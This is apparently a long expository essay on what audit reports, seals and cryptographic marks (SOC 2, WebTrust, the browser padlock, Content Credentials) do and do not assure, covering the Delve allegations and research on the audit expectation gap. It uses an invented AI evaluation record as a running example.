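| Adverse | The problems are so serious and widespread that the description is misleading or the controls are inadequate |
| Disclaimer | The accountant could not get enough evidence, and gives no opinion |

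A vendor with an adverse opinion can still truthfully advertise that it has a SOC 2 report. An accountant can also give a clean opinion despite failed tests, if they think the failures are too minor to change the conclusion.

### An invented report, passage by passage

Suppose that Marlow, an invented accounting firm, has examined the homework assistant's vendor.

| Passage in Marlow's report | What it supports | What it does not support |
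|---|---|---|
| Type 2, 1 January to 30 June 2026 | Marlow tested the controls over those six months | The controls still work in December |
| Categories: security and confidentiality | Marlow considered who can get at pupils' data | The service stays online, respects privacy law or gives correct answers |
| System: the website, its database and the model server | Marlow examined these parts | The phone app, which most pupils use, is secure |
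| Excluded subcontractor: the cloud company that stores the data | The vendor keeps an eye on that company | The cloud company's own controls work |
| Customer's controls: schools close the accounts of pupils who leave | The vendor's controls depend on schools doing this | Anyone has closed the old accounts |
| Test: 25 of 400 software changes; a second engineer approved all 25 | The approval rule usually worked | A second engineer approved all 400 |
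| Opinion: unmodified | The controls were adequate, in Marlow's judgement | Nobody broke in |

If 20 of the 400 changes had gone out without approval, a random sample of 25 would have about a 27% chance of missing all of them. Accountants also use other evidence, but "reasonable assurance" allows for such misses.

Many buyers skip the passages on subcontractors and customers. To learn about the cloud company, the school needs that company's own SOC 2 report, which will also have exclusions. Accountants call the controls left to the customer "complementary user entity controls". According to Forvis Mazars' *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026), financial regulators expect customers to carry them out. For the months since June, the vendor may write a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no accountant examines it.

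The vendor also helped set these limits. Zeltser points out in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that the company under examination defines the system and chooses its auditor. It therefore has an incentive to leave out its weakest processes and to pick a period that avoids known trouble. He advises buyers to ask which systems the report excludes. In this example, a school that asked would learn that the report excludes the phone app.

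None of the passages concerns Northgate's toxicity rate. Marlow could give a clean opinion on a vendor whose model insults pupils, as long as the vendor had made no commitment about toxic output and kept the pupils' data safe.

### From "SAS 70 certified" to "SOC 2 certified"

The AICPA issued an earlier standard, SAS 70, in 1992. It dealt with outsourced work such as payroll, where a contractor's mistakes could end up in the client's accounts. An auditor could examine the contractor's controls once and write a report for all its clients' auditors to use. Demand for these reports grew after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on financial reporting by US public companies.

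Buyers then began asking for SAS 70 reports as evidence of security, and sellers supplied them. But SAS 70 didn't prescribe controls. As Zeltser explains, the provider chose which controls to put forward and the auditor looked only at those, so a company could leave out passwords and backups. By the late 2000s companies were advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although SAS 70 was neither a certification nor a security standard. The research firm Gartner called the misuse "deceptive and harmful".

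Starting in 2010, the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three kinds of report, partly to meet a demand that SAS 70 had met poorly. SOC 1 continues SAS 70's work on financial reporting. SOC 2 covers security and related matters, using set criteria and a written statement from management. SOC 3 is a short public summary of a SOC 2 examination. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, the full SOC 2 report is for readers who know enough about the system and the service to understand it.

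The change supplied the missing criteria, but companies soon went back to advertising as they had before. Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing SOC 2 evidence, listed "SOC 2 Type II" as "Compliant" under the heading "Compliance Certifications" on its own security page. But CPAs never use the word "compliance" in a SOC 2 examination, and they don't certify anything. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, objects to such badges because they imply that every company has passed the same test. One report may cover security alone, while another covers all five categories.

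Many buyers treat the report like a badge. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments that demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move on. These buyers may never learn whether the auditor's opinion was clean. The badge is public but the report is restricted, so most people who see the badge can't read the report.

### What a genuine report is worth

Despite these limits, a SOC 2 report is meaningful evidence. Pawlicki says that SOC 2 is "not a certification" but provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* also describes that level as reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance requires the accountant to gather enough evidence for a high degree of confidence, which takes more than a review of the vendor's paperwork. The accountant must be independent of the vendor and can lose a licence for signing a false report.

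Marlow's report is probably the school's only evidence from an outsider who has looked inside the vendor's operations. A regular test of who can open pupils' messages is useful, and measuring the model's replies could not replace it. A careful reader can also learn a lot from the failed tests, which a vendor would be unlikely to advertise.

The comparison with financial audits has limits. It comes from the organisation that owns the SOC brand, and it describes what the rules require, which some accountants may not do. A federal oversight board inspects the audits of US public companies, whereas the main check on SOC 2 work is peer review, in which other accountants examine a firm's work. Firms must have a peer review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Zeltser knows of no firm that has been disciplined for a lax SOC 2 examination.

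### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar examinations in days. It went through Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme, and raised $32 million in July 2025. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, working with other customers, accused it of faking the results.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and accounting firms then signed them without real checking. The writer says more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms, and that the platform supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, which clients could adopt with a click. Before the writer's own company had done any work, Delve offered it a public security page listing a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts)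 that it never had.

The main documents are draft reports exposed by a leaked spreadsheet. A security practitioner's blog, jcmunera, repeats the claim that 494 SOC 2 reports shared 99.8% of their content. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of the 494 were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

Similar wording alone would prove little, because accountants use standard language for much of a report. Matching tests and results would be more suspicious, since companies with different systems should need different tests. But these were drafts, and an honest accountant could start from a template with the conclusion filled in and change it after testing. The accounting firms' working papers would show whether and when anyone did the tests. It would also help to know whether any of the drafted conclusions changed.

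DeepDelver is anonymous and has a grievance against Delve, so the account calls for some caution. But the writer admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them, and people rarely invent facts that reflect badly on themselves. The admission also means that the customer was partly responsible, since its managers have to vouch for the description in any SOC 2 report.

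Delve denied the allegations on 20 March, according to TechInformed. It said that it did not conduct audits or issue "fake" reports, that only independent licensed auditors issued the final reports and opinions, and that customers could bring their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. In April it added, "We have never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance (2026), though DeepDelver had not accused it of signing any. The dispute is over who wrote the conclusions and whether the people who signed them had tested anything.

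Hills reports that Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and that Y Combinator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. WeMoral says a class action followed. Neither event shows that any particular report was false. If some were, the companies that relied on them may also face liability, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns.

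### LiteLLM and the two ways to be misled

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that lets a company's software send requests to many AI models. Gateways handle valuable passwords and keys. In the same month as the Delve allegations, LiteLLM shipped malware that stole login details. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* traces the malware to a compromised component that LiteLLM depended on.

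The discovery was partly luck, as it was with TanStack two months later. According to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026), a bug in the malware shut down a user's computer, and he investigated. On 25 March, LiteLLM's website was still advertising SOC 2 and ISO 27001, both obtained through Delve. (ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Unlike SOC 2, it offers companies a certificate.)

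The evidence doesn't establish that fake audits let the malware in, though the two stories together suggest it. A project with excellent controls can still download a poisoned component, so the malware is weak evidence that LiteLLM's report was false, and even a flawless report wouldn't have ruled out an attack.

A buyer can draw a wrong conclusion from a SOC 2 report because the report is false or because the buyer reads too much into it. If an accountant claims to have tested controls and did not, the inference fails at step 3, and the buyer can't repair it by reading more carefully; someone has to check the accountant's work. If the report is true but covers a different system, an earlier period or a different question, the inference fails at a later step, and an attentive buyer can often find the problem in the report itself.

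LiteLLM's buyers had reason to check whether its SOC 2 report covered how the company built and released its open-source package, since a report on a hosted service might not cover that at all. TechInformed notes that LiteLLM offered its reports to enterprise customers on request. Users of the free version could see the SOC 2 claim on the website but had no obvious way to find out what the report covered.

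LiteLLM dropped Delve soon afterwards. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would "recertify" with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and was looking for independent auditors to verify its controls. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later told customers where to get the new report. The new auditors may well be better, but the word "recertify" repeats the old misreading.

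### What accountants think of fast, cheap reports

Accountants were complaining about the market before the Delve story broke. In February 2026, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of companies selling SOC 2 software, some of which promised results within weeks or hours. Most are not CPA firms and can't give an opinion, so some have built networks of accounting firms that can. One experienced examiner said that any five reports from such a network would differ only in the client's logo.

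The accountants quoted there compete with these networks, so they have a commercial reason to object. They acknowledge that the software can help, for example by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems instead of through dozens of screenshots. They worry specifically that a hurried examiner will ask the client whether a control works and accept the answer.

Under the AICPA's ethics guidance, a software company could compromise an accountant's independence by setting the examination fee as part of a package, imposing a fixed deadline, or charging the accountant for access to evidence (Journal of Accountancy, *SOC engagements*, 2026). Advertising a guaranteed "clean audit" may break the rules too, and the accountant remains responsible even if someone else does the advertising. DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for a package that included SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a penetration test,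 after an opening offer of $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. A low price limits how many hours an accountant can spend on the work, though it doesn't prove that nobody did it.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) tells peer reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to spot template reports. Where they see warning signs, they should compare several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards. This comparison should expose a firm that uses one template for everything, but it is less certain to catch a firm that does so only sometimes. If a fifth of a firm's reports came from a template, five picked at random would include the two or more needed for a match only about 26% of the time.

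In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, a CPA, thinks the AICPA should also police the use of its logo. That would address the badges, which peer review doesn't cover. But the AICPA doesn't object to certification in general. According to a notice in the Journal of Accountancy, it is piloting an "assurance certification" for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and expects to launch it fully in early 2027.

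The AICPA is revising SOC 2 as well. The draft criteria add points about AI, including data poisoning, attempts to manipulate a model through its prompts, and monitoring of models in use (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). They would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the rules for how managers describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

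The AI additions are "points of focus", matters to consider when applying a SOC 2 criterion, and a company doesn't have to satisfy every one. So a buyer in 2028 who sees "SOC 2" on an AI company's website will still have to read the report to learn whether anyone tested the controls on its model.

### What a cryptographic signature would change

If accounting firms signed every SOC 2 report cryptographically, some simple frauds would become much harder. The homework assistant's vendor could not change "qualified" to "unmodified", or remove the page of failed tests, without invalidating the signature. If state licensing boards issued the signing certificates, nobody could pose as a CPA without stealing a key.

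Digital signatures would have done little about the conduct alleged at Delve, because the accounting firms allegedly signed willingly and their signatures would have been valid. DeepDelver also claims that some of the supposedly American auditors were firms in India working through US shell companies, in which case a signing certificate would have shown the shell company's name.

A timestamp on an early draft could have shown that the conclusions came before the tests, but timestamps can't prove that an accountant had no conclusion in mind, or on file, before testing began.

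The most striking evidence was that 494 reports were nearly identical, and someone had to read the text to notice this. Digests alone would not have revealed it, because near-identical reports have unrelated digests.

A public log of signed reports would be more useful, even if it showed only the firm, the date and the digest of each report. Outsiders could see if a firm with a handful of accountants had signed hundreds of reports in a month, and peer reviewers would know which firms to examine. The log would work only if buyers refused reports that weren't in it.

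Signing the evidence might help more than signing the accountant's opinion. A cloud company could sign an export of a client's access settings, which would be much harder to fake than a screenshot, and the accountant could verify the signature with the cloud company's public key. But much of the evidence in a SOC 2 examination comes from people, and a signature on the minutes of a board meeting can't show that the board met.

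## The audit expectation gap

Buyers who treat a SOC 2 report as a certificate of good security are making a mistake that researchers have studied for about fifty years in financial audits. In a financial audit, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a fair picture and are free of serious errors. If the company collapses soon after a clean opinion, the public tends to blame the auditor. Auditors usually reply that the managers were responsible for keeping the company in business. Accountants call the difference between these views the audit expectation gap.

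### Three definitions

Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, introduced the term "expectation gap" in 1974. He defined it as the difference between the level of performance accountants envisage and the level users of accounts envisage, according to *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report by the international accountants' body ACCA.

In the same year, the AICPA set up a commission, later chaired by Manuel Cohen, to consider whether a gap existed between what the public expected or needed and what auditors could reasonably accomplish. The Cohen Commission concluded in its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) that such a gap did exist.

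These definitions leave out bad work. Suppose an investor and an auditor agree that the auditor should count the stock in a company's warehouse, and the auditor never goes. Their expectations match, so by Liggio's definition there is no gap, although the investor has good reason to complain. Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher in New Zealand, raised this objection and proposed a broader measure in *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society* (1990), her doctoral thesis. She compares what society expects of auditors with how well society thinks they perform, and splits the difference into three parts:

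`E − P = (E − R) + (R − D) + (D − P)`

Here E is what society expects, R is what it can reasonably expect, D is what the existing rules require, and P is the performance society perceives.

| Part of the gap | Meaning | Invented example | Porter's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable expectations (E − R) | People expect more than auditors could sensibly do | An investor expects the auditor to find every theft, however small | Education and better communication |
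| Deficient standards (R − D) | People reasonably expect a duty that no rule imposes | Auditors could cheaply warn a regulator about a major fraud, but no rule makes them | Wider auditing standards |
| Deficient performance (D − P) | People think auditors do their existing duties badly | The auditor must count the stock and does not go | Stricter enforcement |

Under Porter's test, a duty is reasonable if it fits the auditor's role in society and its benefits exceed its costs. Auditors and investors may judge this differently. Whether performance counts as deficient also depends on reputation, since people may think badly of auditors who have done everything the rules require.

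### What the surveys found

Porter surveyed people in New Zealand in 1989, including auditors, company officers, financial analysts, lawyers, journalists and members of the public. Quick (2020), in *The audit expectation gap*, a review of the research, reports how she divided the gap between the three parts:

- 50% came from deficient standards
- 34% came from unreasonable expectations
- 16% came from deficient performance

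She and Gowthorpe later compared the gap in New Zealand and the UK in *Audit expectation*, published by the Scottish accountants' institute. Quick reports that the gap was about as wide in both countries, but that deficient standards were still the largest part of it in New Zealand, while unreasonable expectations were the largest part in the UK.

A more recent survey comes from Sri Lanka. In *Whether the audit expectation-performance gap is expanding amid changes in audit landscape?*, Kumari and Ajward (2023) updated Porter's list of duties and collected 1,025 usable questionnaires. They attributed more than half of the gap to deficient standards, 25% to deficient performance and 19% to unreasonable expectations.

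These percentages depend partly on the questionnaire. Kumari and Ajward asked about 49 duties, which they had already sorted into 20 that auditors have, 15 that auditors ought to have, and 14 that nobody should expect of them. A longer list of unreasonable duties could have increased the share attributed to unreasonable expectations. Porter's 1989 survey asked about 30 duties and her comparison with the UK asked about 51, so small differences between the surveys mean little.

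Some expectations of auditors are clearly too high. Quick cites a 1994 survey of US investors in which 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no serious errors, and 71% wanted the same assurance about fraud. Auditors sample and use judgement, so they can't offer absolute assurance at any realistic price.

### Knowledge, performance and evolution

ACCA divides the gap differently, into three parts. The knowledge gap is between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do. The performance gap is between what auditors do and what the rules require. The evolution gap is between what the rules require and what the public wants.

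ACCA surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. Only 34% chose the correct description of an auditor's role, which was to give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair and free of material mistakes. The test was strict, because one wrong answer was that an auditor "verifies" that the accounts have no material mistakes. But readers of signed AI records must similarly distinguish a signer's statement from an established fact.

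Most respondents (55%) agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job properly, and 70% wanted audits to evolve to prevent failures. Fewer (34%) would accept even a small rise in fees to pay for more work.

People who knew what auditors do also asked less of them. Of those who identified the role correctly, 46% accepted the present limits on auditors' responsibility for fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought auditors verify the accuracy of accounts. ACCA concludes that better knowledge would lead to more realistic demands. That may be right, but both the correct answer and the one accepting present limits were carefully qualified, so some people could have chosen both because they like cautious wording.

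ACCA defines the overall gap as the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what it wants them to do. Someone who wants auditors to prevent company failures and wrongly believes they already do is satisfied, so for that person there is no gap until the belief is corrected. Porter's measure has the same weakness because it uses perceived performance. Both measure disappointment, so they can miss a buyer who relies too heavily on an audit and hasn't yet been let down.

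### The convenience of blaming the public

Critics of the profession argue that accountants have an interest in blaming the gap on public ignorance, because educating investors is easier than raising standards, which would require auditors to do more work and accept more risk. ACCA, whose members are accountants, concedes that some in the profession may have used the public's lack of knowledge to resist change, but says that this ignorance neither invalidates calls for auditors to do more nor excuses poor work.

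Most of the survey evidence supports the critics. Two-thirds of Porter's original gap, and about four-fifths of the one in Sri Lanka, came from standards and performance. Regulators' inspectors also keep finding auditors who failed to test a client's assumptions or controls properly. The UK result is more favourable to the profession, but it depends on where the researchers drew the line between reasonable and unreasonable duties. ACCA notes that expectations can rise as auditors become able to do more, so a demand that is unreasonable today may be reasonable in ten years.

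### WebTrust, an accountant's opinion as a digital seal

In September 1997 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart launched WebTrust, a seal that an online shop could display after an accountant had examined it. *Electronic Commerce Assurance* (1997), a Yankelovich Partners survey of 1,003 online users commissioned by the AICPA, found that 85% said they would not give their credit card number when buying online. The seal would make them more likely to buy, said 46%, while 47% said it would make no difference. According to the Journal of Accountancy, an AICPA committee thought such work could bring accountants between $2 billion and $11 billion a year.

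Koreto (1997), in *In CPAs We Trust*, describes how the scheme worked.

1. The shop disclosed its business practices, such as how long it took to fill an order.
2. An accountant examined those disclosures, the handling of orders, and the protection of customers' information.
3. If the shop met the criteria, the accountant wrote a report, and the shop posted it and displayed the seal.
4. A shopper could click on the seal to reach a page run by VeriSign, a security company, which confirmed that the shop was entitled to it.
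5. The accountant examined the shop again about every 90 days, and could have the seal withdrawn.

Anyone could copy the seal's image in ten minutes, so the VeriSign page confirmed that the seal was genuine, roughly as signature verification does for an AI record. The regular re-examination gave some protection against later changes.

The WebTrust seal meant only that an accountant had found that a shop's practices and controls met its criteria. Pacini and Sinason (1999), in *The Law and CPA WebTrust*, warned that shoppers might think the accountant guaranteed the quality of the goods. They recommended a notice to correct this, but added that a very strong or prominent one might scare off both shoppers and the shops that paid for the seal.

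Some of the people promoting WebTrust encouraged the misreading. VeriSign's project manager compared it to buying a Rolex from a reputable jeweller instead of from the boot of someone's car. A shopper who goes to a good jeweller mainly wants a genuine watch, but WebTrust's accountants did not examine the goods.

Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust Assurances*, tested how people interpret the WebTrust seal by giving 106 accounting students a case about a company selling online. The seal covered only the company's business and security practices, but it did not increase the students' confidence in them. Instead, it raised their opinion of the quality of the products. Perceived product quality was also the most important influence on whether they would buy from a site with the seal.

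This is one study of students and an imagined purchase, so it can't establish how common the error was among real shoppers. But accounting students should understand an accountant's seal better than most people, which makes the result more worrying. If parents read Northgate's toxicity record the same way, they might conclude that the homework assistant is good at maths.

A later experiment, *The effects of WebTrust assurance on consumers' web purchase decisions*, found that the seal made people more willing to buy, and that losing it had more effect than gaining it. This is compatible with Houston and Taylor's result, since a seal can increase sales through people's false beliefs about it.

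Other shoppers didn't know the seal. *Do Consumers Understand the Role of Privacy Seals in E-Commerce?* tested 143 students with three genuine seals and one made from clip art. Eleven students said they recognised WebTrust, and 21 said they recognised the fake. But 60 recognised TRUSTe, a much more common seal, and recognising a seal is different from trusting it, so the study goes too far in suggesting that any official-looking picture might be equally persuasive. Still, a check that depends on clicking the seal doesn't protect people who are satisfied with its appearance.

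### Why WebTrust failed

The AICPA's president predicted more than 400 WebTrust seals within a year. After six years the official list had 41 sites, and some didn't seem to display the seal, according to Accounting Today's *Sons of WebTrust?* In the UK, only two businesses had registered almost a year after the launch, Accountancy Age's *Institutes' WebTrust scheme ignored* reported. The AICPA eventually handed the programme to the Canadian institute and put another company's seal on its own website.

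Accounting Today's *Remembering WebTrust* suggests two main reasons. Credit card companies already limited a shopper's loss to about $50, so few people needed the seal's protection. Shoppers also didn't think of accountants as experts on websites. A study of WebTrust's third version, *Webtrust Sm (Version 3.0)*, similarly found that accountants were not the most trusted provider of such assurance. Cost probably mattered too, since an examination took an estimated 50 to 100 hours of an accountant's time.

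Barrett and Gendron (2006), in *WebTrust and the "commercialistic auditor"*, blame the profession's leaders for treating the WebTrust seal mainly as a way to make money. The AICPA's plans support that view, but a commercial motive alone doesn't explain WebTrust's failure, since rival seals attracted hundreds of paying sites.

WebTrust did better in a specialised version for certification authorities. Accounting Today's *WebTrust* reports that Microsoft was requiring this kind of assurance from these authorities. Unlike an ordinary shopper, Microsoft had the expertise to read the criteria and the power to refuse an authority that lacked a report.

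### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor should tell the reader how much checking they did. For reasonable assurance, the level in a SOC 2 report, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the information is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the auditor does substantially less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a serious error. Most large US companies that have their sustainability reports checked choose limited assurance.

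In *Managing Expectations* (2025), Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues tested whether investors understand the difference between reasonable and limited assurance. They recruited 110 experienced auditors, and 117 MBA students to stand in for private investors. Everyone read the same disclosure about a fictional company's water use. Some received an auditor's report giving reasonable assurance, and others one giving limited assurance. All participants then rated their confidence in the disclosure from 1 to 11.

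| Readers | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| Investors | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The investors noticed the difference but lowered their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups largely agreed about reasonable assurance, so the gap was confined to limited assurance. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before continuing.

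The study measures excess confidence directly, which the surveys of disappointed users can't do. But it uses auditors' opinions as the benchmark, and auditors may be too confident or too cautious. The difference between the two drops is also barely statistically significant, on a one-sided test.

If the result holds more widely, a label such as "limited" will lower readers' confidence by less than it should. Proposed assurance levels for AI audits could have the same problem. For example, a school that receives a signed record of a quick review may trust it only slightly less than a record of a full examination, when it should trust it much less.

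### Longer and plainer audit reports

An obvious remedy is to explain the audit better in the audit report. Quick summarises several studies that gave readers a longer or reworded version.

| Study | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1991 | MBA students | The longer report changed readers' views, but also raised expectations about matters it did not cover |
| Australia, 1994 | Auditors, directors, creditors, shareholders, students and others | New wording removed some differences between auditors and users, and created others |
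| UK, 1997 | Auditors and MBA students | The longer report narrowed the gap, though some of the readers' views moved further from the auditors' |
| Hong Kong, 2001 | Bankers and auditors | Views moved closer on matters the report covered, but the gap could widen in the long run |
| UK, 2001 | Auditors, financial directors, analysts and bankers | The longer report worked for the matters it covered |

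Explanations seem to correct beliefs about the matters they address. They are less reliable at correcting other beliefs, and the 1991 study suggests that they can make those worse. Quick calls this a halo effect, in which a fuller report improves the reader's opinion of things the report doesn't discuss. Similarly, Houston and Taylor's students took an accountant's seal as a sign of good products.

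If Northgate added three pages on how it measured toxicity to the homework assistant's record, the school might understand the 2.4% better but also mistakenly become more confident in the assistant's privacy controls. Northgate could prevent that error by stating that it did not test privacy, but it can't list everything it didn't test.

The studies also asked people to read a report, but ACCA quotes the UK's competition authority as saying that most people will never read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. Education has produced some larger improvements. Quick cites an Irish study in which students misunderstood auditors' work much less after taking an auditing course, although a US study found that significant differences between students and professional auditors remained. A regulator could train its staff this way, but training every parent would be impractical.

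### Porter's three parts in a signed AI evaluation

Suppose the homework assistant sends a pupil an abusive reply, and the school complains to Northgate, whose signed record gives a toxicity rate of 2.4%. The appropriate response may depend on which of Porter's three parts of the gap led to the complaint.

- **Unreasonable expectations.** A parent saw "independently tested" beside a green tick and thought the assistant would never be abusive. No affordable test could promise that, and a rate of 2.4% predicts some toxic replies. Northgate and the vendor should explain the figure better.
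- **Deficient standards.** The school expected Northgate to test long conversations in children's language, but Northgate used short, polite questions. Longer conversations would have been practical and affordable to test, but no standard required them. Explaining the figure wouldn't make the test any more useful, so a regulator or a group of buyers should require the better test.
- **Deficient performance.** Northgate's published method says that a person reviews a sample of the automatic toxicity verdicts, and nobody did. Here someone needs the power to inspect Northgate's work and penalise it.

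A signature helps mainly with deficient performance, because Northgate can't easily deny that the record is its own. Like the accountants before it, Northgate has an interest in treating every complaint as a parent's misunderstanding.

The comparison with financial audits is limited because financial auditors work to detailed, settled standards, so an investigator can compare what an auditor did with what the rules required. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) notes that Japan had no statutory audit specifically for AI, so auditors had to plan the purpose, scope and timing of each voluntary audit themselves. Without an agreed list of duties, D in Porter's formula has no fixed value. If Northgate skips a check that most experts would make but no rule requires, the school can blame Northgate's work and Northgate can blame the lack of a standard.

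Financial auditors also need a licence. When the US Congress debated the Securities Act of 1933, it considered having government employees audit companies but chose independent licensed accountants, according to Corporate Crime Reporter (2018). Two public bodies now oversee the accountants who audit listed companies. Northgate needed no licence to sign its toxicity record. Repeating Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment for AI would also be hard, because without a recognised profession it is unclear whose confidence should serve as the benchmark.

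Financial auditors also have reason to be careful because shareholders and creditors who lose money often sue them. The law was less clear for WebTrust, where the shopper was not the accountant's client. Pacini and Sinason cite a 1921 New York case in which a court held that the news company Dow Jones did not owe a legal duty to everyone a mistaken report might mislead. They thought similar reasoning might protect accountants from negligence claims over WebTrust, though no court had yet decided the point. The school would face similar uncertainty if the vendor had hired Northgate.

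Anyone with the model, the dataset and the script can repeat Northgate's test, whereas an auditor's opinion on a set of accounts rests on many judgements that an outsider can't easily repeat. But a company's accounts for 2025 will always describe that year, while the vendor can replace the homework assistant's model the day after Northgate signs, and the test result would then describe a model the assistant no longer uses.

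## What the public infers from cryptographic marks

Parents choosing a homework assistant would probably see a green tick on the vendor's website, not Northgate's signed record. Experiments on how the public interprets signed AI audit results seem scarce. The nearest evidence concerns two cryptographic marks that people already see, the padlock in web browsers and the signed histories that some cameras and editing programs attach to pictures.

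### The browser padlock

For years, browsers displayed a padlock beside a web address if the connection used HTTPS, which encrypts data travelling between the browser and the site. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate for its address. A thief can register an address that looks like a shop's and get a certificate for it, and browsers would then show the padlock there too. The padlock would still be accurate, because the connection encrypts whatever a customer sends to the thief, including card numbers.

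Most people misunderstood the browser padlock. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a Google survey of 1,880 people, 89% of whom had misconceptions about it. In the UK, only 5% of adults understood it, according to Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*. When the Google researchers asked people to judge whether a site was trustworthy, only 23% to 44% mentioned the padlock. Those who mentioned it said they would be put off an imaginary purchase if it was missing.

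A missing padlock is a better reason to distrust a site than a padlock is to trust one. The slides by von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a security company's finding that 82.7% of phishing attacks, which use fake messages and sites to steal people's details, had certificates in early 2021. TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* reports that only 14% of the top million sites supported HTTPS in 2013, but that over 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows later used it.

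Suppose one in 100 links to online shops leads to a fake, and 83% of the fakes and 95% of the genuine shops have a padlock. Seeing a padlock lowers the chance that a shop is fake from 1% to about 0.9%, while a missing padlock raises it to about 3.3%. The encryption still works, but the padlock has become almost useless as a sign of honesty because thieves can get one nearly as easily as genuine shops can.

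Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) that it would replace Chrome's padlock icon. Its reasons, as quoted by the technology site 9to5Google, were that HTTPS had become normal and no longer needed a special sign, and that misunderstanding the padlock was "not harmless", since nearly all phishing sites had it too. Google said that 11% of people understood the padlock, a figure probably from the same survey. The FBI had told the public in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a padlock, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. From version 117, Chrome used a "tune" icon instead, which people associate with settings.

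Google had previously looked for clearer symbols. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, by Felt, Reeder and colleagues, tested 40 icons and seven short phrases on thousands of people. Removing the padlock avoids the false reassurance but doesn't teach anyone what HTTPS does.

### What Content Credentials record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording a picture's history. A camera that follows the standard adds a signed entry to the picture's file. The entry can include the photographer, the date and the place. Editing programs can add their own entries. Readers usually view this record, called Content Credentials, by clicking a small symbol on the picture. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and some websites remove it.

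A provenance record does not establish that a caption is true. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a genuine photograph that seems to show a meteor falling into a volcano. The meteor probably came down about 10 kilometres away, and the angle of the shot made it look closer. An accurate record of the camera, date and edits would not correct a caption saying that the meteor hit the volcano.

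Manufacturers know about this limit but don't always make it prominent. Sony advertises its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a paid service for photographers, with the phrase "a clearer basis for trust in your work". A footnote explains that the service's reports verify how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true.

### Signed pictures and trust in the news

A mark can raise people's trust without making that trust any better founded. The largest of these experiments, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026), measured only whether trust rose. Its 6,114 participants were adults in the US, the UK and Norway. Each saw six previews of news articles, three from a widely trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one (in the UK, BBC News and The Sun). The researchers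 randomly varied how much information about each picture's history appeared beneath it.

The table gives the average changes on seven-point scales, compared with having no label.

| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its pictures | Clarity about the picture's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Logo, source, date, place and a note on edits | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
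| Full details, including how the picture was verified | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The large sample and random assignment make this good evidence that detailed labels raise trust, at least when readers notice them. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that their labels were unusually prominent. The logo alone didn't raise trust in the US.

Every picture was genuine, so the results can't show that readers were right to become more trusting. A label that made people believe everything would have produced the same scores. Where the real details weren't public, the researchers invented some of them and used standard filler text for the edits, so some of the extra trust may have come from details nobody had verified.

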